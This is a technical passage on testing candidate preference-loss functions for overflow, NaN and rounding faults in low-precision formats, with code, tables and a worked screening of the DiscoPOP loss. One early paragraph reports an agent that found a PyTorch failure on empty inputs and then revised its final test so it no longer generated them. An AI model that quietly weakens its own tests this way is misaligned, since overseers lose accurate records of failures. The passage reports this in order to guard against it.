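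Documentation supplied 78% of the properties in that study, but a loss that a model has just invented has no documentation beyond its rationale and comments. A search can partly compensate by trying each proposed property on losses whose behavior is already known. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar filter for programming problems, discarding any property that contradicts a known correct answer. On 100 problems, its model wrote a correct solution 63% of the time and judged solutions correctly 87% of the time, or 93% with the filter. For preference losses, the filter could run each new test on the DPO, hinge and squared losses. The squared loss would fail a monotonicity test, so the search would report failures of that test but not reject candidates because of them.

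Tests can also get weaker as a model revises them. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent found that a PyTorch function failed when the list of dimensions to rearrange was empty. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated empty lists. A model revising the DBAQL test could likewise set the minimum batch size to two, leaving no record of the NaN. The search should save every failing input, including those the final generator excludes.

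## Testing for overflow, underflow and NaN in low precision

Gradient comparisons and random tests work best in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are too small to hide other faults. But training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, and a loss that passes every test in 64 bits can return infinity or NaN in 16 bits.

### Range and spacing

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and a power of two. The exponent bits set the format's range, and the fraction bits set the spacing between neighboring numbers. Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 has finer spacing and a narrower range. Bf16 (bfloat16) has the range of 32-bit fp32 but only 8 significant bits, 7 stored and one implied.

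| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value above 0 | Next number after 1 | exp(x) overflows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 and 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.00000012 | 88.7 |
| bf16 | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.0078 | 88.7 |
| fp16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00098 | 11.1 |
| fp8, E5M2 | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 | 11.0 |
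| fp8, E4M3 | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 | 6.1 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the largest value. The largest fp16 value is just below 2¹⁶, so exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 16 × log 2 ≈ 11.1. For bf16 and fp32, the largest value is just below 2¹²⁸, so the threshold is about 128 × log 2 ≈ 88.7. At β = 0.05, the exponential term in CELL overflows when ρ is below about −222 in fp16 or about −1,770 in bf16.

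Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined the two 8-bit formats in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*. They converted only the inputs of large matrix operations to fp8 and left the outputs in higher precision, so a loss function seldom runs in fp8. If it did, it would behave differently on different hardware. One of the formats, E4M3, has no infinity, and Vasilev (2026) found in *Golden Ruler* that converting 1,000 to it gives 448 in some implementations and NaN in others. The industry specification allows both. According to *ZYFA* (2026), a paper on attention code for AMD processors, E4M3 also rounds probabilities below 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) to zero. Taking the logarithm after that rounding would give −∞.

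### Logarithms of exponentials

The DPO loss is −log σ(x), and there are several ways to code it that are equal in exact arithmetic. In fp32 they give these results:

| Code | Value at x = −100 | Slope at x = −100 | Value at x = 20 | Slope at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 100 | −1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| `-log(sigmoid(x))` | ∞ | NaN | 0 | 0 |
| `log(1 + exp(-x))` | ∞ | NaN | 0 | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
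| `log1p(exp(-x))` | ∞ | NaN | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| `-logsigmoid(x)` | 100 | −1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

At x = −100 in fp32, the sigmoid computes 1/(1 + exp(100)). The exponential overflows, the quotient becomes 0, and log 0 is −∞, so the loss is infinite. The gradient is NaN because it multiplies the logarithm's infinite slope by the sigmoid's zero slope. In fp16 the same failure occurs at values of x closer to zero, so it happens much earlier in training. If the code rounds every step to fp16, the sigmoid reaches zero just below x = −11.1. If it works in fp32 internally and rounds only the result, the sigmoid stays nonzero down to about x = −17.3.

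The `logsigmoid` function avoids the overflow by using a different formula:

log σ(x) = min(x, 0) − log(1 + exp(−|x|))

For negative x, multiplying the top and bottom of 1/(1 + exp(−x)) by exp(x) gives exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)), whose logarithm is x − log(1 + exp(x)). The argument of the exponential is now never positive, so its result stays between 0 and 1.

The function `log1p(y)` computes log(1 + y) without first storing 1 + y. With y = e⁻ˣ, y is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 20, and adding it to 1 in fp32 gives exactly 1, whose logarithm is 0. For small y, `log1p` can keep the small value by using the series y − y²/2 + …. In bf16 the sum rounds to 1 at x ≈ 5.5. Losing the small value matters little for DPO, because the slope isn't lost. `log1p` alone doesn't prevent e⁻ˣ from overflowing when x is large and negative.

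Losses that start from a model's raw scores need the log-sum-exp rewrite. If m is the largest of the scores a₁, a₂, …, then

log Σ exp(aᵢ) = m + log Σ exp(aᵢ − m)

Computing log(exp(100) + exp(98)) directly in fp32 fails because exp(100) overflows. Subtracting the largest score before exponentiating and adding it back after the log gives 100 + log(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 100.13. The largest exponent is then always 0, so the sum of the exponentials lies between 1 and the number of scores. PyTorch's `log_softmax` uses this method. In fp32, code that calls `softmax` and then `log` returns −∞ for a token whose score is 110 below the top one, because the token's probability underflows to 0. The correct log-probability is about −110.

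A similar problem affects the common estimate of KL divergence, exp(d) − 1 − d with d = log(π_ref/π). In exact arithmetic, the estimate is never negative. At d = 0.01 its exact value is about 0.00005, but bf16 rounds exp(0.01) to 1.0078, which makes the estimate −0.0022. With `expm1`, which computes exp(d) − 1 directly, the estimate is about 0.00006.

CELL has no such rewrite. At x = −100 its true value is about 10⁴³, which neither fp32 nor bf16 can store. Gradient clipping doesn't help, because it multiplies the gradient by the cap divided by the gradient's norm, which here is infinity times zero, or NaN. The candidate needs a limit on x before the exponential, which changes the loss.

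### Guards that disappear

Programmers often add a small number to avoid dividing by zero or taking the log of zero. In fp16, any positive number below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, so adding 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹² has no effect. *AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary search that assembled losses from basic operations and computed its logarithm as sign(x) × log(|x| + 10⁻¹²). At x = 0, this gives 0 × (−27.6) = 0 in fp32, but in fp16 it would give 0 × (−∞), which is NaN.

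A guard that keeps a probability p below 1 can fail even in fp32. If code clips p to at most 1 − 10⁻⁸ before computing log(1 − p), fp32 rounds that limit to 1, so p = 1 still gives −∞. In bf16, the limit rounds to 1 for any guard smaller than about 0.002. The code should therefore set the guard according to the precision of the number format, or do that step in fp32.

A guard can also be too large. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025) tested PyTorch's cosine similarity in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*. The function replaced any vector length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, so for a vector of length 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ it returned 0.84 instead of 0.91. The calling program then reported a cost of 0.160 instead of 0.090. A check for NaN would have missed this error because nothing overflowed.

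### Groups with equal rewards

If the answers in a GRPO group are all right or all wrong, the rewards have a standard deviation of zero and each advantage is 0/0. Adding 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation makes each advantage 0 in fp32 but leaves it NaN in fp16.

Rounding can cause a less obvious fault when all the rewards are equal. Suppose eight answers each have reward 0.1 and the code adds the rewards one at a time in fp32. The computed mean is then too high by 7 × 10⁻⁹. If the code uses that mean to compute the standard deviation, the result is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and every answer gets an advantage of −0.93 instead of 0. Adding a guard of 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation only reduces this to −0.41, while a guard of 10⁻⁴ makes it negligible. The code can also set the advantage to zero whenever the largest and smallest rewards are equal. Alternatively, it can subtract the mean without dividing by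 the standard deviation, as Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) do in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*.

Preference losses that use the spread of ρ across a batch have a related problem at the start of training, when every ρ is 0. If the code takes the square root of the variance, backpropagation multiplies the square root's infinite slope at 0 by the variance's slope of 0, and the first gradient is NaN.

### Log-probabilities near −300

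The spacing between floating-point numbers grows with their size. Between 256 and 512, neighboring bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so bf16 can store the log-probability of a 300-token answer as −298, −300 or −302 but nothing in between. If an answer has a log-probability of −299.2 under the trained model and −300.7 under the reference model, bf16 stores both as −300 and the gain of 1.5 disappears. If the log-probabilities are instead −298.9 and −301.1, bf16 stores them as −298 and −302, and the gain of 2.2 becomes 4.

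The effect of this rounding depends on β. Near these values, ρ moves in steps of 2 in bf16, compared with 0.25 in fp16 and 0.00003 in fp32. At β = 0.05, a step of 2 increases x by 0.1 and changes the DPO slope from −0.5 to −0.475, which training can probably tolerate. At β = 5, the same step increases x by 10 and changes the slope from −0.5 to −0.00005.

A running total kept in bf16 is worse because it can stop changing. If each token contributes −1, the total reaches −256 and stays there, since −257 lies halfway between two bf16 numbers and rounds back to −256. The code should convert the token log-probabilities to fp32 before adding them, because converting the total afterward can't restore the lost digits.

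### Masked branches

A language model that knows about overflow may protect the DPO loss with a condition:

```python
torch.where(x > -20, torch.log(1 + torch.exp(-x)), -x)
```

At x = −100 in fp32, this correctly returns 100, but its gradient is NaN. PyTorch computes both branches and then selects one. In the backward pass, it sends a gradient of 0 to the unselected branch, where the slope of the exponential overflows to infinity, and 0 × ∞ is NaN. PyTorch then adds this NaN to the −1 from the selected branch, which makes the whole gradient NaN.

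JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* has a shorter example. A function that returns log(x) for positive x and 0 otherwise gives 0 at x = 0, with a gradient of NaN. On the PyTorch forum, Thomas, in *Gradients of torch.where*, traces the same fault through the expression 0/x and concludes that the selection function is working as intended. Frank, also writing there, advises giving the unselected branch a harmless input. For the DPO example, that means a second condition inside the first:

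```python
safe = torch.where(x > -20, x, 0.0)
torch.where(x > -20, torch.log(1 + torch.exp(-safe)), -x)
```

Any value will do for the replacement if it keeps the unselected branch finite, because its gradient is then multiplied by 0. A test that looks only at the value of the loss will miss this fault. (The DiscoPOP loss can produce 0 × ∞ with no condition in its code.)

### What automatic mixed precision covers

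Many training programs use automatic mixed precision, which chooses a number format for each operation. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* (2025) lists the choices. On Nvidia GPUs, matrix multiplications run in 16 bits, while `exp`, `log`, `log1p`, `log_softmax` and `sum` run in fp32. Using fp32 for these operations prevents the fp16 overflow at 11.1 and stops the running total from getting stuck as it does in bf16.

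PyTorch's autocast leaves several of the other faults in place. `sigmoid` isn't on its list of operations that run in fp32, so it runs in the format of its input. For x = −20 in fp16 it returns 0, and the logarithm of 0 is −∞ even in fp32. Adding a small guard constant to an fp16 number also runs in fp16. Log-probabilities already rounded to bf16 stay rounded, and `exp` still overflows in fp32 for inputs above about 88.7.

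The list for CPUs is different and omits `exp`, `log` and `sum`. A candidate tested on a CPU can therefore fail where the same code would work on a GPU. Compiling the code can also change the result. In JAX, `log(exp(100))` returns infinity when run step by step but 100 when compiled, because the compiler cancels the two operations. The test should use the same hardware, settings and compilation as training.

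Fp16 training also needs gradient scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number, initially 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. At β = 0.05 and x = 15, the DPO slope with respect to a log-probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which fp16 rounds to zero. Scaling raises it to about 0.001. If a gradient contains infinity or NaN, the program skips the update and lowers the scale. A candidate that returns NaN for one pair in every batch would therefore never update the model, and the run would look as if the loss were merely ineffective. Bf16 training usually doesn't include this check, so the NaN would reach the parameters.

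### Running the test

The test evaluates the candidate at extreme inputs and compares both the value and the gradient with a more precise calculation:

```python
xs = torch.tensor([0, 1e-4, 1, 6, 12, 18, 50, 89, 104, 1000])

def errors(code, formula, dtype):
    x = torch.cat([-xs, xs]).to(dtype).requires_grad_()
    y = x.detach().double().requires_grad_()
    v, r = code(x), formula(y)
    gv, = torch.autograd.grad(v.sum(), x)
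    gr, = torch.autograd.grad(r.sum(), y)
    return v.double() - r, gv.double() - gr
```

Here `code` is the candidate and `formula` is a stable version of the intended loss. The inputs lie on both sides of the thresholds above. The 64-bit calculation uses inputs already rounded to the low-precision format, so any difference between its result and the candidate's comes from the candidate's arithmetic. To measure the error from rounding the inputs, as with log-probabilities near −300, the tester repeats the 64-bit calculation on the original inputs and compares the two 64-bit results.

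For losses that depend on more than x, the sweep also needs batches with equal rewards, batches in which every ρ is 0, and ordinary batches with one extreme pair. A 64-bit reference also overflows when it computes exp(x) for x above about 709.8. For larger x, SymPy or another arbitrary-precision library can evaluate the formula to 50 digits.

If the reference value fits in the low-precision format but the candidate returns infinity or NaN, the problem is in the code, and a stable rewrite will usually fix it. Rejecting the candidate for this could discard a good formula. If the reference value is itself too large for the format, as with CELL at x = −100, the problem is in the formula, and the search should report the ρ at which the formula overflows for each planned β.

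When both results are finite, the test needs a tolerance. A tolerance suited to fp32 would fail every bf16 result, because rounding to bf16 alone can change a number by 0.4%. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code, which sets its limits from measured noise. For each part of a model, the system measures how much the gradient differs between two identical runs, and between bf16 and fp32 versions of a trusted implementation. A gradient fails if its error is more than four times the larger difference. The error was at most 3.44 times that difference in correct runs and at least 4.35 times in runs with known faults, so the limit of four narrowly separated them.

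A search can do the same with the DPO loss. It runs `-logsigmoid(x)` in bf16 at each test point, records the error and allows a candidate a few times that error. It can then check that the tolerance is tight enough by running `-log(sigmoid(x))`, which must fail. Wen and colleagues inject known faults for this reason wherever a tolerance might be loose enough to hide one.

### Tools that look for numerical bugs

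Researchers have built tools to find such inputs automatically. Herbie, from 2015, samples inputs to a formula, measures the rounding error against arbitrary-precision arithmetic and searches for a rewrite with less error. Two later tools, DEBAR and GRIST, work on neural networks. DEBAR computes the range of values that can reach each operation and flags operations that could receive an invalid value. GRIST uses gradients to move a program's inputs toward values that cause a failure.

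*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines and extends both ideas in a tool called RANUM. The paper's running example is a loss that takes the logarithm of a softmax. With inputs, weights and biases between −10 and 10, the scores passed to the softmax can range from −210 to 210. A softmax output can then round to 0 in fp32, so RANUM flags the logarithm. It then finds inputs that cause the failure and proposes limits on earlier values to prevent it. On 63 network designs with 79 known defects, RANUM produced failing inputs every time and took about a seventeenth of GRIST's time. In 37 of 40 cases, its fixes were at least as good as the developers'.

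These tools detect infinity and NaN. The Soft Assertion Fuzzer of Sharmin and colleagues also detects wrong finite results, such as the cosine similarity above. For each of 61 unstable functions, they trained a small classifier to predict whether raising or lowering the input will bring it closer to a failure. Their tool found all 79 known bugs and 13 new ones in 15 programs from GitHub, although developers had confirmed only one of the new ones. For a preference loss that depends on x alone, a fixed sweep can check for the same failures with almost no compute. The tools are more useful for candidates with many inputs, where nobody can list the dangerous combinations in advance.

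### Precision in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning of language models is sensitive to rounding even when nothing overflows. One program generates the answers quickly, and another recomputes their probabilities to train the model. Both use the same weights but perform the operations in different orders, so they round differently and compute different probabilities. Losses such as GRPO's treat the two sets of probabilities as equal.

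Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch between training and inference to the coarse spacing of bf16 numbers. Measured over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in fp16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. In bf16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before accuracy collapsed. In fp16, accuracy reached 99%. Generating answers in fp32 and training in bf16 was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

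Other groups have confirmed that fp16 reduces the disagreement, but the effect on the final model varies. *Relax* (2026) reports that switching a 4-billion-parameter model from bf16 to fp16 cut the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The fp16 run learned faster at first, but the final rewards were nearly equal. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fp16 together with another precision fix stopped an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from losing variety during training.

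Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that changing the number format was not enough to prevent collapse in their experiments. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the disagreement small, which rounding alone wouldn't explain. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small errors grow.

Where the rounding happens also seems to matter. Ke and colleagues kept bf16 but used fp32 to store the intermediate results of the step that encodes token positions. All four models they trained had collapsed under the default settings, and none did after this change. Yet in the three models they measured, the change reduced the initial disagreement by only 3% to 22%. The developers of ZAYA1-8B tried fp16 and returned to bf16. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), they run a few operations in fp32 in both programs, including the output layer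 and the summing of the cross-entropy loss.

Rounding can also erase weight updates. A weight of 0.02 has bf16 neighbors about 0.00012 away, so if each update adds 0.000001, the rounded weight changes only after about 61 updates. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies systems that keep the weights in fp32 for training and copy them to bf16 for generating answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed at each step, and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. Gao and Gao replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding that is correct on average, and computed the loss on the rounded copy. In 25 matched comparisons, their method did better in 18 and worse in one, with a mean gain of 6.1 points.

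A test of the loss function alone can measure how sensitive a candidate is to these faults, but it can't find them. If the typical error in a token's log-probability is 0.0122 in bf16, the token's probability ratio changes by about 1.2%. Over 1,000 tokens with independent errors, the logarithm of the whole answer's ratio would be off by about √1,000 × 0.0122 ≈ 0.39, so the ratio would be off by a factor of about 1.5. That exceeds PPO's usual clipping limit of 1.2 before the model has changed. A tester can add errors of about 0.0122 to each token's log-probability and record how much the gradient changes.

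The number format can also affect which candidate wins a search. Qi and colleagues compared several reinforcement learning losses and found that they performed almost identically in fp16 but very differently in bf16, where some collapsed. A search that trains every candidate in bf16 may therefore select a loss because it tolerates rounding errors, and that advantage could vanish in fp16.

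## A worked example: screening the DiscoPOP loss

The DiscoPOP loss fails some of the most obvious tests and still trains good models, so it shows what a screening can and cannot decide. It blends the logistic loss of DPO with an exponential loss:

f(x) = (1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−x)) + s × exp(−x), where s = σ(x/τ) and τ = 0.05

The weight s rises quickly, from below 0.01 at x = −0.25 to above 0.99 at x = 0.25, so the loss goes from almost purely logistic to almost purely exponential over that range. At β = 0.05, the range is ρ = −5 to ρ = 5.

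This is Lu and colleagues' corrected version, which depends only on x. GPT-4's code has no τ and sets s = σ(ρ), which gives the same s at β = 0.05. The results below are for the corrected version unless the text mentions GPT-4's code.

### The slope at the starting point

Near x = 0 the exponential curve lies above the logistic one, at 1 compared with 0.69. As x rises through zero, both curves fall, but the weight moves from the lower curve to the higher one. The product rule shows which effect is larger:

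f′(x) = [s(1 − s)/τ] × [exp(−x) − log(1 + exp(−x))] − (1 − s)/(1 + exp(x)) − s × exp(−x)

The first term comes from the moving weight, and the other two come from the falling curves. At x = 0, s is ½ and the slope becomes

f′(0) = (1 − log 2)/(4τ) − ¾

With τ = 0.05 the first part is 1.53, so the slope is +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO. Gradient descent on any pair therefore first lowers ρ, which makes the model favor the rejected answer.

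SymPy can do the same calculation, and the last two lines search numerically for the points where the slope changes sign:

```python
from sympy import *

x = symbols('x', real=True)
tau = symbols('tau', positive=True)
s = 1/(1 + exp(-x/tau))
f = (1 - s)*log(1 + exp(-x)) + s*exp(-x)
g = diff(f, x)

g.subs(x, 0)                      # equals (1 - log(2))/(4*tau) - 3/4
g = g.subs(tau, Rational(1, 20))
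nsolve(g, x, (-0.2, -0.1), solver='bisect')    # -0.1186
nsolve(g, x, (0, 0.1), solver='bisect')        # 0.0720
```

The loss falls to 0.786 at x = −0.119, rises to 0.878 at x = 0.072 and then falls toward zero. At x = 0 it is 0.847. The rise is a fault, and interval arithmetic can prove it without a root finder. For x between −0.01 and 0.01, the first term of the slope is at least 1.18 and the other two subtract at most 0.84, so the slope is positive throughout.

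DiscoPOP passes the other tests of the curve. It is smooth and never negative. Its slope tends to 0 as x rises and to −1 as x falls, and the slope's magnitude never exceeds 1.

The slope at zero changes sign at τ ≈ 0.102, and the rising stretch disappears completely at about 0.11. In GPT-4's code, s = σ(ρ) = σ(x/β), so β acts as τ, and anyone who raised β above 0.11 would have removed the rising stretch by accident. The corrected version fixes τ at 0.05, so the stretch remains at every β.

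### Errors in the published formulas

The paper describes the loss as having "negative gradients at the starting point", but the derived gradient there is positive. The phrase may refer to the direction of the update, which is negative. The paper's own figures also imply a positive gradient at zero, since the loss rises from a minimum of 0.785929 at −2.3714 to a maximum of 0.87829 at 1.44012.

Those two positions are labelled βρ, which is x, but they don't fit that label, since the loss is 2.46 at x = −2.3714 and 0.24 at x = 1.44012. They do fit x/τ, which equals ρ at β = 0.05, because dividing the turning points found above by 0.05 gives −2.371 and 1.440. The counts of movie-review pairs above, below and between these positions use the same label and probably also refer to ρ. The boundaries would then be 20 times closer to zero in x than the label implies.

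The formula has errors as well. The table compares the printed versions by their slope at x = 0 with β = 0.05.

| Version | Difference from GPT-4's code | Slope at x = 0 | Behavior far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's code | none | +0.78 | falls toward 0 as x rises |
| Main text, November 2024, first line | logistic weight is s − 1 | +8.2 | falls without limit as x falls |
| Main text, November 2024, second line | none | +0.78 | falls toward 0 as x rises |
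| Main text, June 2024 | s = σ(ρ/τ) | +29.9 | falls toward 0 as x rises |
| Appendix | exp(x) in place of exp(−x) | +1.8 | rises without limit as x rises |

The two lines from November 2024 are supposed to be equal. Someone who implemented the first would train the model to prefer rejected answers, because the loss keeps falling as x falls. In Lu and colleagues' June 2024 version, the weight has the right sign, but the formula divides ρ, rather than βρ, by τ, which makes the switch 20 times as abrupt as in the code. Comparing each formula's gradient with that of GPT-4's code at x = 0 and a few other points would expose all of these errors.

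We cannot tell from the same comparison what GPT-4 intended. It wrote in a code comment that the blend depends on "log ratio magnitudes", but σ(ρ) depends on the sign of ρ as well as its size. With a literal magnitude, s = σ(|ρ|), the exponential part would also dominate on badly ranked pairs, making their gradients unbounded, so the code may be better than what the comment describes.

### Finding the rising stretch with random inputs

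At β = 0.05, the rising stretch runs from ρ = −2.37 to ρ = 1.44, a width of 3.81. If a sign test draws ρ uniformly between −100 and 100, each draw lands there with probability 3.81/200, or 1.9%, so 100 draws find the stretch about 85% of the time. If the range is −1,000 to 1,000, 100 draws find it only 17% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,570 draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

Comparing values is much less sensitive than testing the slope, which can find the fault with one well-placed input. A test that draws two values of ρ between −100 and 100 fails only when the larger ρ has the higher loss, which happens for about 0.17% of pairs. A hundred pairs find the fault about 16% of the time. For PADLL, however, only the value test works, because the fault is a jump.

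The tester needs neither calculation if the tests include ρ = 0 as a fixed example, because the slope has the wrong sign there. A grid in x from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01 also works, because 19 of its points fall on the rising stretch.

### The whole curve passes the calibration test

DiscoPOP is not convex, because its expansion around zero, 0.847 + 0.784x − 2.19x², curves downward. Its positive slope at zero is therefore not enough to reject it. A tester must check the whole curve to see whether the expected loss is lowest on the side that most raters favor.

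If 60% of raters prefer answer A and a positive x favors A, the expected loss is C(x) = 0.6f(x) + 0.4f(−x), which gives:

| x | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x) | 0.827 | 0.808 | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.738 |

The lowest point is at x ≈ 0.78, on the correct side. Lin's shortcut, which compares f(x) with f(−x), doesn't apply because f(x) is larger than f(−x) for positive x below about 0.208. DiscoPOP is still calibrated, which can be shown directly for every level of agreement η above one half. When x is above 0.208, f(x) < f(−x), so C is lower at x than at −x. For x between −0.208 and 0, C is at least 0.786η + 0.809(1 − η), while at x = 0.48 it is 0.618η + 0.962(1 − η). At η = ½ these values are 0.797 and 0.790, and the gap widens as η grows.

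Calibration depends only on where C is lowest, not on whether gradient descent reaches that point. At x = 0 the slope of C is (2η − 1) × 0.78, which is positive whenever η > ½, so gradient descent starting there moves toward negative x, the wrong side. C also grows without limit as x decreases, so it must have a second, higher minimum at a negative x. For 60% agreement, this minimum is at x ≈ −0.25. A single pair trained from x = 0 in very small steps would settle there.

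The DiscoPOP loss also behaves strangely when raters are evenly split (η = ½). The expected DPO loss is lowest at x = 0, where the model favors neither response. The expected DiscoPOP loss has a local peak there and is lowest at x ≈ ±0.48 (ρ ≈ ±9.6 at β = 0.05), so it pushes the model to favor one response.

### Why training still works

Real training adjusts the same parameters for thousands of pairs, so an update for one pair moves ρ for others, sometimes upward. From its starting point, a pair has to gain only 1.44 in ρ to pass the peak, or about 0.005 per token for a 300-token answer. Past the peak the slope is negative, so gradient descent keeps increasing ρ. The loss rises by less than 0.1 from the left-hand minimum to the peak, then falls by almost 0.9 on the other side. This is probably why the reversed start does so little damage at β = 0.05.

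It may have a detectable effect. Lu and colleagues compared models trained with DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP, and the DiscoPOP model ranked the smallest share of held-out pairs correctly. They remark that this accuracy doesn't correlate closely with MT-Bench scores.

The explanation also predicts trouble at small β, because the turning points are fixed in x and spread apart in ρ:

| β | Minimum at ρ | Maximum at ρ |
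|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

At β = 0.01, a pair must gain 7.2 in ρ before the loss starts to help. DiscoPOP failed at this setting when Lu and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. The model kept writing mostly negative ones, and its reward was about 0.15. The researchers suspected that it was stuck in the minimum on the left, and the positions in the table support that.

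### Two explanations for the collapse at large β

The collapse at β = 2.5 and β = 5 happened in the same experiment. The loss spiked, readings were 0 and outputs were NaN. Lu and colleagues suspected that a large gradient in the non-convex part of the curve caused the collapse.

The arithmetic suggests a second possibility. GPT-4's code computes the exponential and the weight separately and then multiplies them. In fp32 and bf16, exp(−x) overflows to infinity when x is below about −88.7. At that point x/τ is about −1,774, so the weight s has long since underflowed to zero, and 0 × ∞ is NaN. The required ρ depends on β:

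| β | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ below which the loss is NaN | −1,774 | −177 | −88.7 | −35.5 | −17.7 |

The runs that converged used β between 0.025 and 1. A ρ of −35.5 is a large movement, but a run that has already become unstable could reach it. This ρ averages about −0.6 per token over 60 tokens, the limit for generated reviews in that experiment.

This would fit all three symptoms. Just above the overflow point, the loss on a pair is close to −x, so a pair approaching that point produces a spike of up to 88. The NaN then passes through the gradient into the parameters. The reading of 0 could come from the logging code. Lu and colleagues adapted their training code from Hugging Face's alignment-handbook, and by default Hugging Face's preference trainer replaces NaN and infinite losses in the log with an average of the losses since the last log entry. Once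 every loss is NaN, the log shows 0.

None of this proves that the overflow caused the collapse. The filter would hide a NaN from any source, and something must first have driven a pair down to x = −88.7. Ordinary instability at a large β could have done that, in which case the overflow only completed a collapse that had already begun. The gradient explanation also has a weakness, because DiscoPOP's slope with respect to ρ never exceeds β in size, which is also the limit for DPO. In the non-convex part the slope reaches only 0.82β, though it changes sign over a very short distance.

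A single rewritten line would separate the two explanations. Since s × exp(−x) = exp(log σ(x/τ) − x), the code can combine the exponents before exponentiating:

```python
m = torch.sigmoid(x / tau)
logistic = -F.logsigmoid(x) * (1 - m)

unstable = logistic + m * torch.exp(-x)
stable = logistic + torch.exp(F.logsigmoid(x / tau) - x)
```

At x = −100, the first version returns NaN, while the second correctly returns 100 with a slope of −1. If a run at β = 2.5 still collapsed with the second version, the overflow would not be the main cause of the collapse. Gradient clipping can't show whether the overflow is the main cause, because it leaves a NaN in place. Since rewriting the formula fixes the overflow, a search should repair this candidate instead of rejecting it.

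Low precision also affects the rising stretch. When log-probabilities near −300 are stored in bf16, ρ can only be −2 or 0 on that stretch at β = 0.05.

### Would rejecting it have been a mistake?

A search that required monotonicity, or a negative slope at x = 0, would have rejected DiscoPOP before training. How much that would have mattered depends on how well DiscoPOP performs, so the table compares it with two DPO models, one trained by Lu and colleagues and the other the official model from Hugging Face. The figures after ± are standard errors.

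| Measure | DiscoPOP | DPO, retrained | DPO, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.916 | 7.888 | 7.810 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 13.21 ± 1.02% | 11.23 ± 0.97% | 11.99 ± 1.00% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 14.78 ± 0.67% | 12.81 ± 0.66% | 14.73 ± 0.71% |
| Wins against the starting model, adjusted for length | 65.18 ± 0.32% | 63.34 ± 0.30% | 59.88 ± 0.41% |

DiscoPOP's gain of 1.98 points over the retrained DPO model is weak evidence that it is better, because the gain is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the two errors are independent. After adjustment for length, the official DPO model matches DiscoPOP against GPT-4. DiscoPOP's advantage is clearest in the last row, but the two DPO models differ by 3.5 points in that row, which is more than DiscoPOP's lead over the better one. The standard errors also don't include variation between training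 runs.

Results on other tasks were similar. On summarization, DiscoPOP's summaries beat human-chosen ones 87.6% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 88.3% for DPO's. In the movie-review experiment, DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than DPO at β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 while staying closer to the reference model. DiscoPOP looks about as good as DPO, and perhaps slightly better in places. Rejecting it would have been a false rejection, but a minor one, since PADLL did about as well on AlpacaEval 2.0.

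Lu and colleagues propose that the odd shape may help by catching pairs with noisy or incorrect labels. In the movie-review data, 1.35% of the training pairs ended up between the two turning points, and the better review in these pairs was hard to identify. A separate classifier scored how positive each review was, and the preferred and rejected reviews' scores differed by 0.98 on average in these pairs, compared with 3.86 across the whole dataset.

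The evidence for this idea is thin. Pairs with similar reviews give any loss little to learn from, so their ρ could easily stay near zero under DPO too. Checking this would require the same measurement on a DPO model. The published averages for the two outer groups also appear to be swapped. As printed, the 92% of pairs above the maximum differ by 1.14 and the 6% below the minimum by 4.09, which gives an overall average of 1.32. Swapping them gives 3.86, the overall average the paper reports. With that correction, the pairs below the minimum are nearly as ambiguous as those in between, so ambiguity is not particular to the rising stretch. A more direct experiment would flip a known share of the labels and compare DiscoPOP with DPO and with robust DPO, which was designed to handle flipped labels.

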